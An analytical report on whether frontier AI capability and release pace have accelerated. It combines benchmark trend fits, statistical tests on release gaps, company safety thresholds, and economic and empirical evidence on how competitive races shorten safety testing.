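- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools

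Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant pace |
| Reasoning split | two independent lines | reasoning models and other models each have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break | the data determine whether and when the pace changed |
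| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | the pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | the pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | the pace grows by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | the score becomes infinite at a finite date |

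Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version contained only record-setting models, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third recorded the best score so far on each day, which stayed flat until a new model beat it. The fourth joined the records with straight lines, so the score rose a little every day.

Epoch AI included the fourth version because more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose the technology improves by 12 points a year. If a company releases once a year, its best public model is almost 12 points behind the technology just before each launch. If it switches to monthly releases, its model is never more than 1 point behind. The public score rises unusually fast during the switch, even though research has not sped up. Joining the records with straight lines reduces this effect.

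To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data and measured how well it predicted the later data. It then added one more observation to the early data and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI had chosen in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. Predicting later data is a tougher test than fitting past data, because a flexible curve can match past scores and still predict badly.

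Three of the four measures had accelerated, regardless of how the data were prepared. Across those three, fitting separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. It also warns that "reasoning" is a loose label. Companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer around the same time, and the curves can't separate the effects of those changes.

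WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on writing code with so few attempts and no tools. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change.

Epoch AI later updated the ECI part of this analysis with the September 2026 edition. The highest score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The trend line for reasoning models also started nearly 5 points above the line for other models, which equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

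The reasoning models' line is straight, so the index shows one acceleration in 2024 and then roughly steady progress until at least June 2026. The models from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 came an average of 44 days apart. At 14 points a year, that gap would produce steps of about 1.7 points, close to the actual average of 1.8.

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 167.9 on the model's release date, 9 November, and its 90% prediction interval ends at about 173.9, so the new score is at the upper edge. GPT-6 Astra was less than 2 points above the line when it came out. Fable 5.2 may be the first sign on this index of a second acceleration, but a steady trend should still produce a score that far above the line about one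 time in twenty.

### Limits of the scales

All these rates assume that a point is worth the same amount everywhere on the scale. That assumption comes from item response theory, the statistical method behind the ECI. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses this version:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. For a question with a = 1 and b = 0, models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% chance of answering correctly. The method treats the three steps as equal, although they add 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. This is a sensible way to handle tests near their ceiling. But another formula could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, turning a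 straight line on the ECI into a curve. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that the index is better suited than METR's horizon to measuring the general pace of progress, but concedes that it is an abstract number with no human score for comparison.

The scores are also too imprecise to measure most single steps. From GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5, the 90% intervals for record-setting models are 3.6 to 6.4 points wide, and the largest step is 3.2 points. Comparisons over longer periods are more reliable but can still be inconclusive. The extreme ends of the intervals imply gains of 15 to 27 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to o1, and 10 to 19 from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5. These ranges overlap, so the apparent slowdown between the two periods could be measurement error. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of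 the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. If Epoch AI used this version to score Fable 5.2, the comparison with September's trend line is only approximate.

Epoch AI's recalculations change the size of the steps between models as well as the list of records. It gave GPT-5.2 Pro about 152 points in a comparison of American and Chinese models, but 155.1 in the September edition. GPT-5's lead over o3-pro is 2.5 points in the September edition and half that in the edition that ends in December 2025. A capability jump should therefore be calculated from two scores in the same edition.

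A revision of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September 2026 had an even larger effect. When GPT-6 Astra launched, OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that it performed similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol on that index. A few days later, after the revision, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra 6 points ahead. The same two models could therefore be used as evidence of either a stall or a large step forward, depending on the version of the index.

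Neither index includes speed in its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A customer might care more about the time saved than about the extra 7 percentage points.

The choice of tests may also exaggerate the acceleration. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's study rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers automatically. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that horizons had begun to double every three and a half months instead of every seven, but raises the same concern about METR's tasks. It points out that the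 ECI also sped up in 2024. However, the same focus on checkable tasks could have raised both measures, so the ECI is weaker confirmation than it seems.

In 2026, METR also has too few tasks that the best models fail. It estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so without enough failures it has to extend a curve beyond the data, and a small change in the curve can add or remove many hours. Globaia puts the longest horizon in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours and repeats METR's warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's series therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down after the spring of 2026.

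## How can a real change of pace be told from chance?

The average gap between record-setting models fell from 58 days in 2024 to 44 days after the spring of 2025. These averages cover only fifteen gaps in total, and a failed training run or a late safety finding can delay any one launch by weeks, so the averages would differ somewhat even if the underlying pace had stayed the same. A statistical test estimates how large a difference chance alone could produce.

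### A procedure that readers can repeat

1. Write down the counting rule before looking at the dates: which companies and models count, and which day counts as the release.
2. Choose the break date, which separates the earlier period from the later one, for a reason that doesn't depend on the gaps. The launch of a rival's product would do.
3. List the release dates and check each one. Epoch AI, for example, dates the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to 25 January 2024, although OpenAI announced that model on 6 November.
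4. Work out the mean gap in each period and divide the earlier mean by the later one. A ratio above 1 means that the gaps have shortened.
5. Calculate a 95% interval for the ratio. If it includes 1, the data are compatible with no change.
6. Vary the counting rule in reasonable ways, repeat the calculation, and publish every result.

The methods come from reliability engineering, where the events are breakdowns of a machine that is repaired each time. The usual analysis there also starts by testing for a trend in the gaps between breakdowns, according to Lindqvist's *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007).

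### Releases at a constant rate

In the simplest model, a release is equally likely on every day, however long ago the last one was. The gaps then follow an exponential distribution:

chance that a gap lasts longer than t days = e^(−t/m)

If releases happen at random at a constant average rate, with a mean gap of 50 days, about 18% of gaps are shorter than 10 days and 14% are longer than 100. A constant pace therefore produces clusters of releases and long gaps that are easy to mistake for a change of pace.

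The interval for the ratio follows from this model in three steps. The sum of n exponential gaps has a gamma distribution. Doubling that sum and dividing it by m gives a quantity with a chi-square distribution, which is a special case of the gamma, as the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, explains. This chi-square distribution has 2n degrees of freedom, the number that sets its shape. Finally, dividing two independent chi-square quantities by their degrees of freedom and taking the ratio gives an F distribution. With n₁ gaps in the earlier period, n₂ in the later one and an observed ratio R, the interval is:

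lower end = R ÷ F(2n₁, 2n₂)

upper end = R × F(2n₂, 2n₁)

F(a, b) is the value that an F distribution with a and b degrees of freedom exceeds 2.5% of the time. Printed tables give only these upper values, but NIST notes that the corresponding lower value is 1/F(b, a).

### The test on record-setting models

On the ECI, the five gaps between records from Claude 3 Opus to o1 average 58.4 days, and the ten from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 average 43.5 days, a ratio of 1.34.

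Five and ten gaps give 10 and 20 degrees of freedom. F(10, 20) is 2.77 and F(20, 10) is 3.42, so the interval runs from 1.34 ÷ 2.77 to 1.34 × 3.42, or from about 0.5 to 4.6. (With the earlier of the two possible dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the later mean is 44.1, the ratio is 1.32 and the upper end is 4.5.) The low end would mean that the typical gap had doubled, and the high end that it had shrunk to less than a quarter of its former length. If the pace were constant, a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, would turn up about 55% of the time, so these data can't show a change.

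These gaps also can't show that the pace stayed the same. With five earlier gaps and ten later ones, the earlier mean would have to be 2.8 times the later mean before the interval for their ratio excluded 1. Even if the true mean gap had halved, this test would have detected the change only about one time in four.

Varying the rule moves the ratio a good deal, but every interval still includes 1:

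| Rule | Earlier mean (gaps) | Later mean (gaps) | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 58.4 days (5) | 43.5 days (10) | 1.34 | 0.5 to 4.6 |
| Add the 104 days before Gemini 2.5 Pro to the earlier period | 66.0 (6) | 43.5 (10) | 1.52 | 0.6 to 4.7 |
| Add them to the later period, and include GPT-6 Astra | 58.4 (5) | 52.1 (12) | 1.12 | 0.4 to 3.8 |
| Start at GPT-4 | 107.3 (6) | 43.5 (10) | 2.47 | 0.9 to 7.6 |
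| Ignore improvements of under half a point | 63.0 (4) | 54.4 (8) | 1.16 | 0.4 to 4.7 |

The function *exp_equal_mtbf* in the statistical language R runs a similar comparison and needs only the total time and the number of events in each period.

The exponential model is probably too pessimistic, because the gaps are more regular than it assumes. NIST gives a measure of regularity: divide the mean by the standard deviation and square the result. Exponential gaps score 1. The earlier gaps score about 4 and the later ones about 7.5, although estimates from so few gaps are rough. This regularity makes sense if a better model takes weeks of work that a company can't skip. A score of 4 multiplies the degrees of freedom by four, which narrows the interval to about 0.8 to 2.4. That makes a fourfold speed-up look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a constant pace.

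*Real Option AI* (2025) models a company that chooses between cheap, reversible patches and costly new versions. It predicts frequent patches, and long quiet spells followed by visible jumps. If releases bunch together more than in the exponential model, the intervals in the table are too narrow.

### How many releases are enough?

The number of gaps needed in each period depends on r, the ratio that the test should be able to detect:

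n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln r)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test detects a real change of the chosen size four times out of five. For a halved mean gap, r is 2 and n is 15.7 ÷ 0.48, or about 33 gaps in each period. Detecting a fall of a quarter, roughly what the record list shows, would take about 190 gaps in each period. At one record every 44 days, the later period alone would last 23 years.

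A company with five releases a year needs more than six and a half years to produce 33 gaps. If its pace then doubled, the next 33 would take about three more years. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so under the exponential model nobody could yet expect to detect even a doubling in one company's pace. The number of gaps needed falls in proportion as releases become more regular. With a regularity score of 4, about 8 gaps in each period are enough, and a company with five releases a year produces that many in 19 months.

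Anthropic is a useful test case because its gaps appeared to shorten the most. Epoch AI's table gives 12 gaps between Anthropic models that beat the company's previous best on the ECI. These gaps ended between February 2024 and June 2026 and lasted 204, 112, 124, 125, 87, 75, 55, 56, 73, 70, 42 and 12 days. The three gaps ending in 2024 average three times as long as the four ending in 2026, but the F interval for that ratio is 0.6 to 17, which includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

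A test that uses only the order of the gaps gives a much clearer answer. The later gap is shorter in 58 of the 66 pairs of gaps. Random shuffles of the same gaps would average 33, and fewer than one in a thousand would give a count as far from 33 as 58 is. For OpenAI's 14 gaps up to GPT-6 Astra, the later gap is shorter in 50 of 91 pairs, close to the 45.5 expected by chance.

But Anthropic's result depends on where the list begins and ends. The gap before those 12, from Claude 2 to Claude Instant in 2023, was only 29 days. The next gap after them was 153 days, from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, if no Anthropic model beat Fable 5 in between. With both gaps added, chance alone would produce a pattern this lopsided about 13% of the time. Anthropic very likely sped up between early 2024 and the middle of 2026, but the evidence for a lasting trend is weaker.

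### How the count can mislead

The last gap in the data is usually unfinished. On 1 September 2026, the date of Epoch AI's edition, Claude Fable 5 had held the record for 84 days, and GPT-6 Astra did not replace it until two days later. The later mean of 43.5 days leaves this gap out. Statisticians call such a gap censored because its full length is unknown at the cut-off date. Under the exponential model, the right estimate divides all the days observed by the number of completed gaps, which gives 519 divided by 10, or 51.9 days. The ratio then falls from 1.34 to 1.13. Dropping the unfinished gap makes the recent pace look too fast because a cut-off date is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one. The F interval assumes that each period ends with a release. PTC's *Confidence Intervals*, a help page for reliability software, gives a separate formula for data that stop on a fixed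 date.

Counting variants released on the same day as separate releases causes a different error. OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 came 52.5 days apart on average. Counting the three GPT-5.6 models separately adds two gaps of zero days and cuts the mean to 35, even though the launch dates are the same. Similarly, Dave and colleagues left three benchmarks out of their main analysis because each received about four to six new entries a month, many of them variants or resubmissions by outside users. They also merged labels such as "Google DeepMind" and "Google" so that one company's releases would not appear to come from two.

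Product names are also an unreliable way to count releases. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it in August and November under the same name, while Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in just over two months. A count of names misses these updates, and it counts an existing model as new when a company relabels it. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) adds that one name can cover more than one model, since Anthropic could route requests that triggered Fable 5's safeguards to Opus 4.8. Counting only record-setting models avoids most of these problems.

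Choosing a break date after seeing the data can make a chance difference look like a real change. For example, suppose the break is placed just after GPT-4's 352 days as record holder. The 16 gaps from then to Claude Fable 5 average 52 days, so the ratio is 6.8 and the interval is 1.6 to 267. If the break had been fixed in advance, chance would produce a ratio that extreme, in either direction, only 0.7% of the time. But a list of 17 gaps has 16 possible breaks, and searching them for the most impressive one makes an extreme ratio more likely to turn up by chance. A simple correction multiplies the probability by 16, to about 11%, though this is stricter than necessary because neighbouring breaks share most of their data. Epoch AI's first study of the ECI handled the same problem by estimating the break from the data and giving an interval for its date.

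The Laplace test compares the average date of all the events with the midpoint of the period. If releases are speeding up, more of them fall late in the period, so the average tends to come after the midpoint. Over the 831 days from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5, the records in between fall on day 440 on average, and the midpoint is day 415.5. A constant rate would give a difference at least that large about 69% of the time. If the period starts at GPT-4 instead, that figure drops to 4%, low enough that most researchers would call the trend significant.

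That result may be unreliable. According to *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data* (2018), Lewis and Robinson found in 1974 that the Laplace test often detected trends where none could exist, because the gaps were not exponential. They corrected for this by dividing the test statistic by the ratio of the gaps' standard deviation to their mean. With GPT-4 included, this correction raises the probability from 4% to 7%. The evidence for shorter gaps across the whole list therefore depends on one unusually long gap at the start.

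Pooling releases from different companies can suggest a faster pace even if no company has sped up, because new entrants shorten the combined gaps. More data can't correct this and only makes the misleading result look more certain. It is better to fix the list of companies at the start, calculate a ratio for each, and average the ratios. Three companies with five releases a year each would together supply 33 gaps in a little over two years.

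Even that assumes companies launch independently, which they may not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that four companies released major models between 17 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI launched models within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026. When launches cluster like this, 33 gaps contain less information than 33 independent ones would.

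### A fivefold threshold for capability

AI companies have set thresholds for a dangerous change of pace, but they define them by capability rather than release dates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines three companies' rules into one, under which a model crosses the threshold if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

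The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI, whose rule describes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained "for several months". Anthropic's rule specifies double the normal rate, which Anthropic explains as two years of progress in one. If "several months" means three, the two rules describe the same amount of extra progress. Five times the normal rate for three months produces 15 months of progress, a gain of 12 months, which is also the gain from doubling the rate for a year. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", could fit either.

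To apply the rule, Anterola and colleagues measure the capability rate between a company's new frontier model and an earlier one, then divide it by a baseline rate:

(new score − earlier score) ÷ (years between releases) ÷ baseline rate ≥ 5

The baseline must come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If the baseline were updated continuously, a gradual acceleration would raise it too, and the ratio might never reach five.

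Anterola and colleagues compare a new model with the company's most recent frontier model that is at least three months older. If they always used the previous model, a company that releases every two months would never meet the three-month condition, however fast it improved. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, they skip Opus 4.6, released 61 days earlier, and use Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. The score rose from 145 for Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos, or 43.6 points a year. This is 2.7 times their baseline of 16.4 points a year, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing Mythos with Opus 4.6 would have given a ratio of 3.3.

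Dropping the three-month condition would be a worse solution. Claude Fable 5 came out 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 4.75 points higher in Epoch AI's September table. That is a rate of 145 points a year, more than nine times the baseline on the same scale and well above the threshold. But the 90% intervals for the two scores overlap, and converting a 12-day difference to a yearly rate multiplies any error in it by about 30. The latest model at least three months older than Fable 5 is Opus 4.6, released 124 days before it. Measured from Opus 4.6, the rate is 22 points a year, or 1.4 times the baseline.

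The Mythos calculation also has weaknesses. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the index, which uses different benchmarks from Epoch AI's, and Anterola and colleagues had to read them off a chart. They also take the baseline from only two models. These weaknesses probably don't matter for a fivefold threshold, which requires a gain of about 20 points in three months, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Even Fable 5.2's record score of 174 implies a pace only about 1.8 times the baseline when compared with Fable 5, although the two scores may come from different versions of the index.

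Chance is unlikely to push the rate over a threshold that high, but a doubling or tripling of the pace wouldn't cross it either. Anterola and colleagues add that a company could stay under it by delaying a release, which lengthens the interval and lowers the rate. They would prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, but outsiders rarely know it.

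## Why would competition speed up releases, and what has been measured in other fields?

Release dates and scores can show that the pace has changed, but not why. The usual explanation is a race in which each company shortens testing because it fears a rival will reach customers first. Economists have studied races like this since the 1970s, and a small example with invented numbers illustrates most of the argument.

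### A race between two firms

Two firms finish equally good models on the same day. Each can test its model for three months or for one, and nothing else delays the release. The market is worth 100. If one firm releases first, it wins 80 and the other gets 20. If they release together, they get 50 each. A firm that tests for only one month misses some faults, which cost it 10 on average.

| | B tests for three months | B tests for one month |
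|---|---|---|
| **A tests for three months** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 20, B earns 70 |
| **A tests for one month** | A earns 70, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

If B tests for three months, A earns 70 by testing for one month and 50 by testing for three. If B tests for one month, A earns 40 by testing for one month and 20 by testing for three. So A earns more by testing for one month whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms therefore test for one month and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had tested for three. Neither wins customers from the other by hurrying, because they still release on the same day.

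Releasing two months earlier is worth 30 to a firm in either case, because it gets 80 instead of 50, or 50 instead of 20. The firm will cut its tests if the resulting faults cost it less than 30.

Liability can reverse the result. If courts raise the expected cost of a firm's faults from 10 to 40, both firms test for three months. But this works only if the firm at fault pays. If the same harm of 40 falls equally on both firms, perhaps because a scandal puts customers off AI in general, each firm counts only 20 of the harm it causes. That is less than 30, so both cut their tests and end up with 10 each. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of AI races, assumes that only the firm that skips precautions bears the risk, which makes caution easier to sustain than if the firms shared the harm.

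Lost trust works in a similar way. Suppose a hurried firm that fails publicly loses only its customers, who all move to a careful rival. The expected payoff from cutting tests is then 80 times the firm's chance of avoiding failure, so cutting them stops being worthwhile when the chance of failure exceeds 37.5%. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) assumes a smaller reward for speed, because firms share the market in proportion to their speed. A careless firm that is one and a half times as fast as a careful one gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. If we ignore the cost of precautions, a one-in-six chance of being found out and losing everything cancels that gain. Customers' distrust is therefore a weaker restraint when the first firm to release takes most of the market.

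A lead removes the incentive to cut tests only if it is longer than the time the rival can save by cutting its own. If A finishes its model three months before B, A releases first even if B cuts two months of tests, so neither firm gains by hurrying. If A is only one month ahead, B can release first by cutting its tests, unless A cuts its own too. No fixed pair of choices is then stable, because one firm would always gain by switching. In the game's equilibrium, both firms choose at random, and the leader hurries more often, with A cutting its tests five times out of six and B once in six.

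All of this assumes that shortening the testing would bring the release forward. Even if it would, this explains a short safety testing window but not why the gaps between releases would keep shrinking.

### Research races and market leaders

Older economic models deal with the speed of research, not with how long firms hold a finished product before releasing it. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model of a patent race, each firm pays for its research at the start, and a larger payment raises its chance of success at every later moment. More rivals make each firm spend less, because it is more likely to lose and waste the money. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde instead assumed that firms pay as they go and stop when one of them wins, which leads each firm to spend more when it has more rivals. In both models, the invention arrives sooner when more firms compete.

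AI companies have both kinds of cost. They commit to some computing power long in advance, as in Loury's model, and pay salaries month by month, as in Lee and Wilde's. So it isn't obvious whether another competitor makes any one company work faster, even if it makes the field as a whole faster. Also, unlike the loser of a patent race, who gets nothing, an AI company that launches a month late can still sell its model.

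Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. If a company earns 60 from its current model and would earn 100 from a better one, it gains only 40 by switching, while a newcomer would gain the full 100. But this depends on the leader feeling safe. If a newcomer is about to launch and would leave the leader with 20, launching first is worth 80 to the leader. OpenAI replaced its own record-setting model eight times between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-6 Astra, which suggests it didn't feel safe.

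Philippe Aghion and colleagues combined these opposing effects in 2005. They compared British industries between 1973 and 1994 and found that patenting first rose with competition and then fell, in an upside-down U. In their explanation, firms that are level with each other innovate to escape competition that has already reduced their profits, while a firm that is far behind tries less hard because it expects competition to take most of the reward for catching up. For AI, this suggests that more rivalry would speed up companies near the frontier and might discourage those well behind it. Nobody knows where the curve would peak for AI, and patents measure invention rather than how soon a product comes out.

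### Models of AI races

The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it with equations. Several teams race once to build a transformative AI system, and the team with the highest score wins:

score = capability − safety

Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team chooses its safety level, s, between 0 and 1, and s is also the chance that its system avoids a disaster if it wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

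Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. It will do so if winning, which is worth up to s − Δ to it, is better than letting the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken, so a small lead means little safety, as in the two-firm example.

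Solving the model with e = 1 and μ = 2 gives these risks, where n is the number of teams:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Disaster risk with two teams | Disaster risk with four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(ne) | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | c/(e(n − 1) + 1) | 33% | 60% |
| Everybody's capability | Δ/e | 42% | 61% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous with more competitors, and generally with more information. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and stronger teams cut theirs to stay ahead. But more information doesn't always raise the risk. With e and μ both at 0.5, two teams face a 50% risk if they know nothing, 78% if each knows only its own capability, and 67% if they know everything.

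If real companies behave like these teams, published benchmark scores might encourage haste by showing each company how close its rivals are. But the teams in this model choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose their development speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate. When the firms are level with each other and not too far above the threshold, they both pause, but beyond a certain distance they race.

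That seems backwards, since the danger is greater further above the threshold. One plausible reason is that firms have more to gain by breaking a longer pause. If the threshold rises by half a unit a year, firms one unit above it need to wait two years, and firms four units above it need to wait eight.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which credits this two-firm game to Fudenberg and Koh, adds that pauses are harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. When firms choose repeatedly, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and that threat discourages cheating. Information therefore has the opposite effect from the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. The same 2026 paper describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources from a fixed pool towards speed.

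*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) focuses on how waiting improves safety. Safety after a time τ is 1 − e^(−λτ), where e is now the mathematical constant and λ is the rate of safety learning. If λ were 0.5 a month (an invented value), safety would be 39% after one month and 78% after three. The basic model fixes λ and gives both sides the same value, which the paper lists as a limitation. A company that could raise λ by hiring more safety researchers could shorten its testing window without taking more risk.

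Some researchers have watched people play such games. In the version described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company moves 1 step in each round if it develops safely and 1.5 if it doesn't. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company that is always unsafe covers an average of 13.5 steps instead of 9. Each unsafe round also raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players took more unsafe steps when they were behind and reacted to their opponent's last move.

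This doesn't match the two-firm example with a one-month lead, where the leader cuts its tests more often. Real players may respond more to being behind than to the threat of being overtaken. The experiment supports the idea that competition itself changes how much risk people accept, but its players didn't face a board, a regulator or customers, as firms do.

### Competition among structural biologists

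Science offers better evidence because researchers also race to be first and some fields keep detailed records. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the public Protein Data Bank, which assigns objective quality measures to each structure. Hill and Stein (2025) used these records in *Race to the Bottom* to study how competition affects their work.

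In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who spends longer on a project improves its quality but risks someone else publishing first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so Hill and Stein expected scientists to rush those most. They rated each structure's potential using only what scientists could know before the project began. Structures with higher potential did attract more competition, and scientists finished them faster and at lower quality.

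Important proteins might be harder to study, which could explain the lower quality without any rushing. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the most promising structures from these scientists should have suffered just as much. The pattern was weaker among them, which points to competition as a cause. Hill and Stein put the cost of improving the low-quality structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

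The reward for coming first was modest. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. If the market in the two-firm example were split in the same proportion as citations, the winner would get about 56 and the loser 44. A firm would then gain from cutting the tests only if the resulting faults lost it less than 6. Scientists hurried for this small reward, which suggests that low quality did them very little personal harm.

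Structural biology is the closest measured parallel to a safety testing window, since the scientists themselves decided when the work was good enough. It supports the claim that fear of a rival can shorten that stage, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI. An AI company may lose far more than a fifth of its reward by coming second, which should make it hurry more, but it can also lose customers or face lawsuits over a bad model. It can also repair a model after release, which makes an early launch less risky. And low quality in structural biology means a less accurate protein shape, which isn't the same as an unsafe product.

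### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since the early 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for reviewing drugs, in return for fees from drug companies. It aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or 6 months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

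In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether the FDA's review deadlines had made drugs less safe. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how they looked for changes in the timing of approvals, using approval times for all new drug compounds that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Congress had made the deadlines' effect easier to test in 1997 by shortening the standard deadline but not the priority deadline. If approvals cluster just before a deadline, and the cluster moves when the deadline does, the deadline is affecting the decisions.

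The trade magazine MM+M reports that since 1993 the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the last two months before a deadline. Of these, 14% later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs.

FDA officials disputed the finding in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study. They said the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the result from the agency's records. Carpenter's team corrected its data and still reported more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The dispute matters because the percentages correspond to only about 14 drugs in one group and 6 in the other. If five of those 14 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 10% and 5%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

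The deadline may not have caused the extra problems. Reviewers may have approved safe drugs quickly and kept the doubtful ones until the last moment, and those drugs would then have had more problems even with unlimited review time. A cluster of approvals that moves with the deadline shows that the deadline affected timing, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

The FDA study is weaker evidence about AI than the protein study, because the pressure to hurry came from Congress rather than a rival, and the FDA had no product to sell. At most, it is evidence of how a fixed deadline affects safety checks, which would be relevant if an AI company committed to a launch date before finishing its tests. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his co-authors advised the FDA to rely more on staff and less on deadlines, arguing that this would keep reviews just as efficient without the added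 risk. Their conclusion applies to AI too. More staff can make reviews faster, so a shorter review is not necessarily a worse one.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Two AI companies have put a version of the race argument into their own safety policies. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI can change the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area that OpenAI tracks, such as cybersecurity, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It can then adjust its requirements in that area only if it

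- judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledges the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected release would raise the risk for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI doesn't mention lost customers. The last condition is meant to prevent a "race to the bottom", and it would partly succeed. If every company followed this rule, none could be the first to lower its safeguards, but one company that ignored it could lead the others to lower theirs to just above its own level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared.

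In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI attributes its more frequent releases to advances in reasoning, which let it improve models without always needing a major new training run. It added automated tests to keep up. This explanation is technical, but a company would be unlikely to cite pressure from rivals in such a document.

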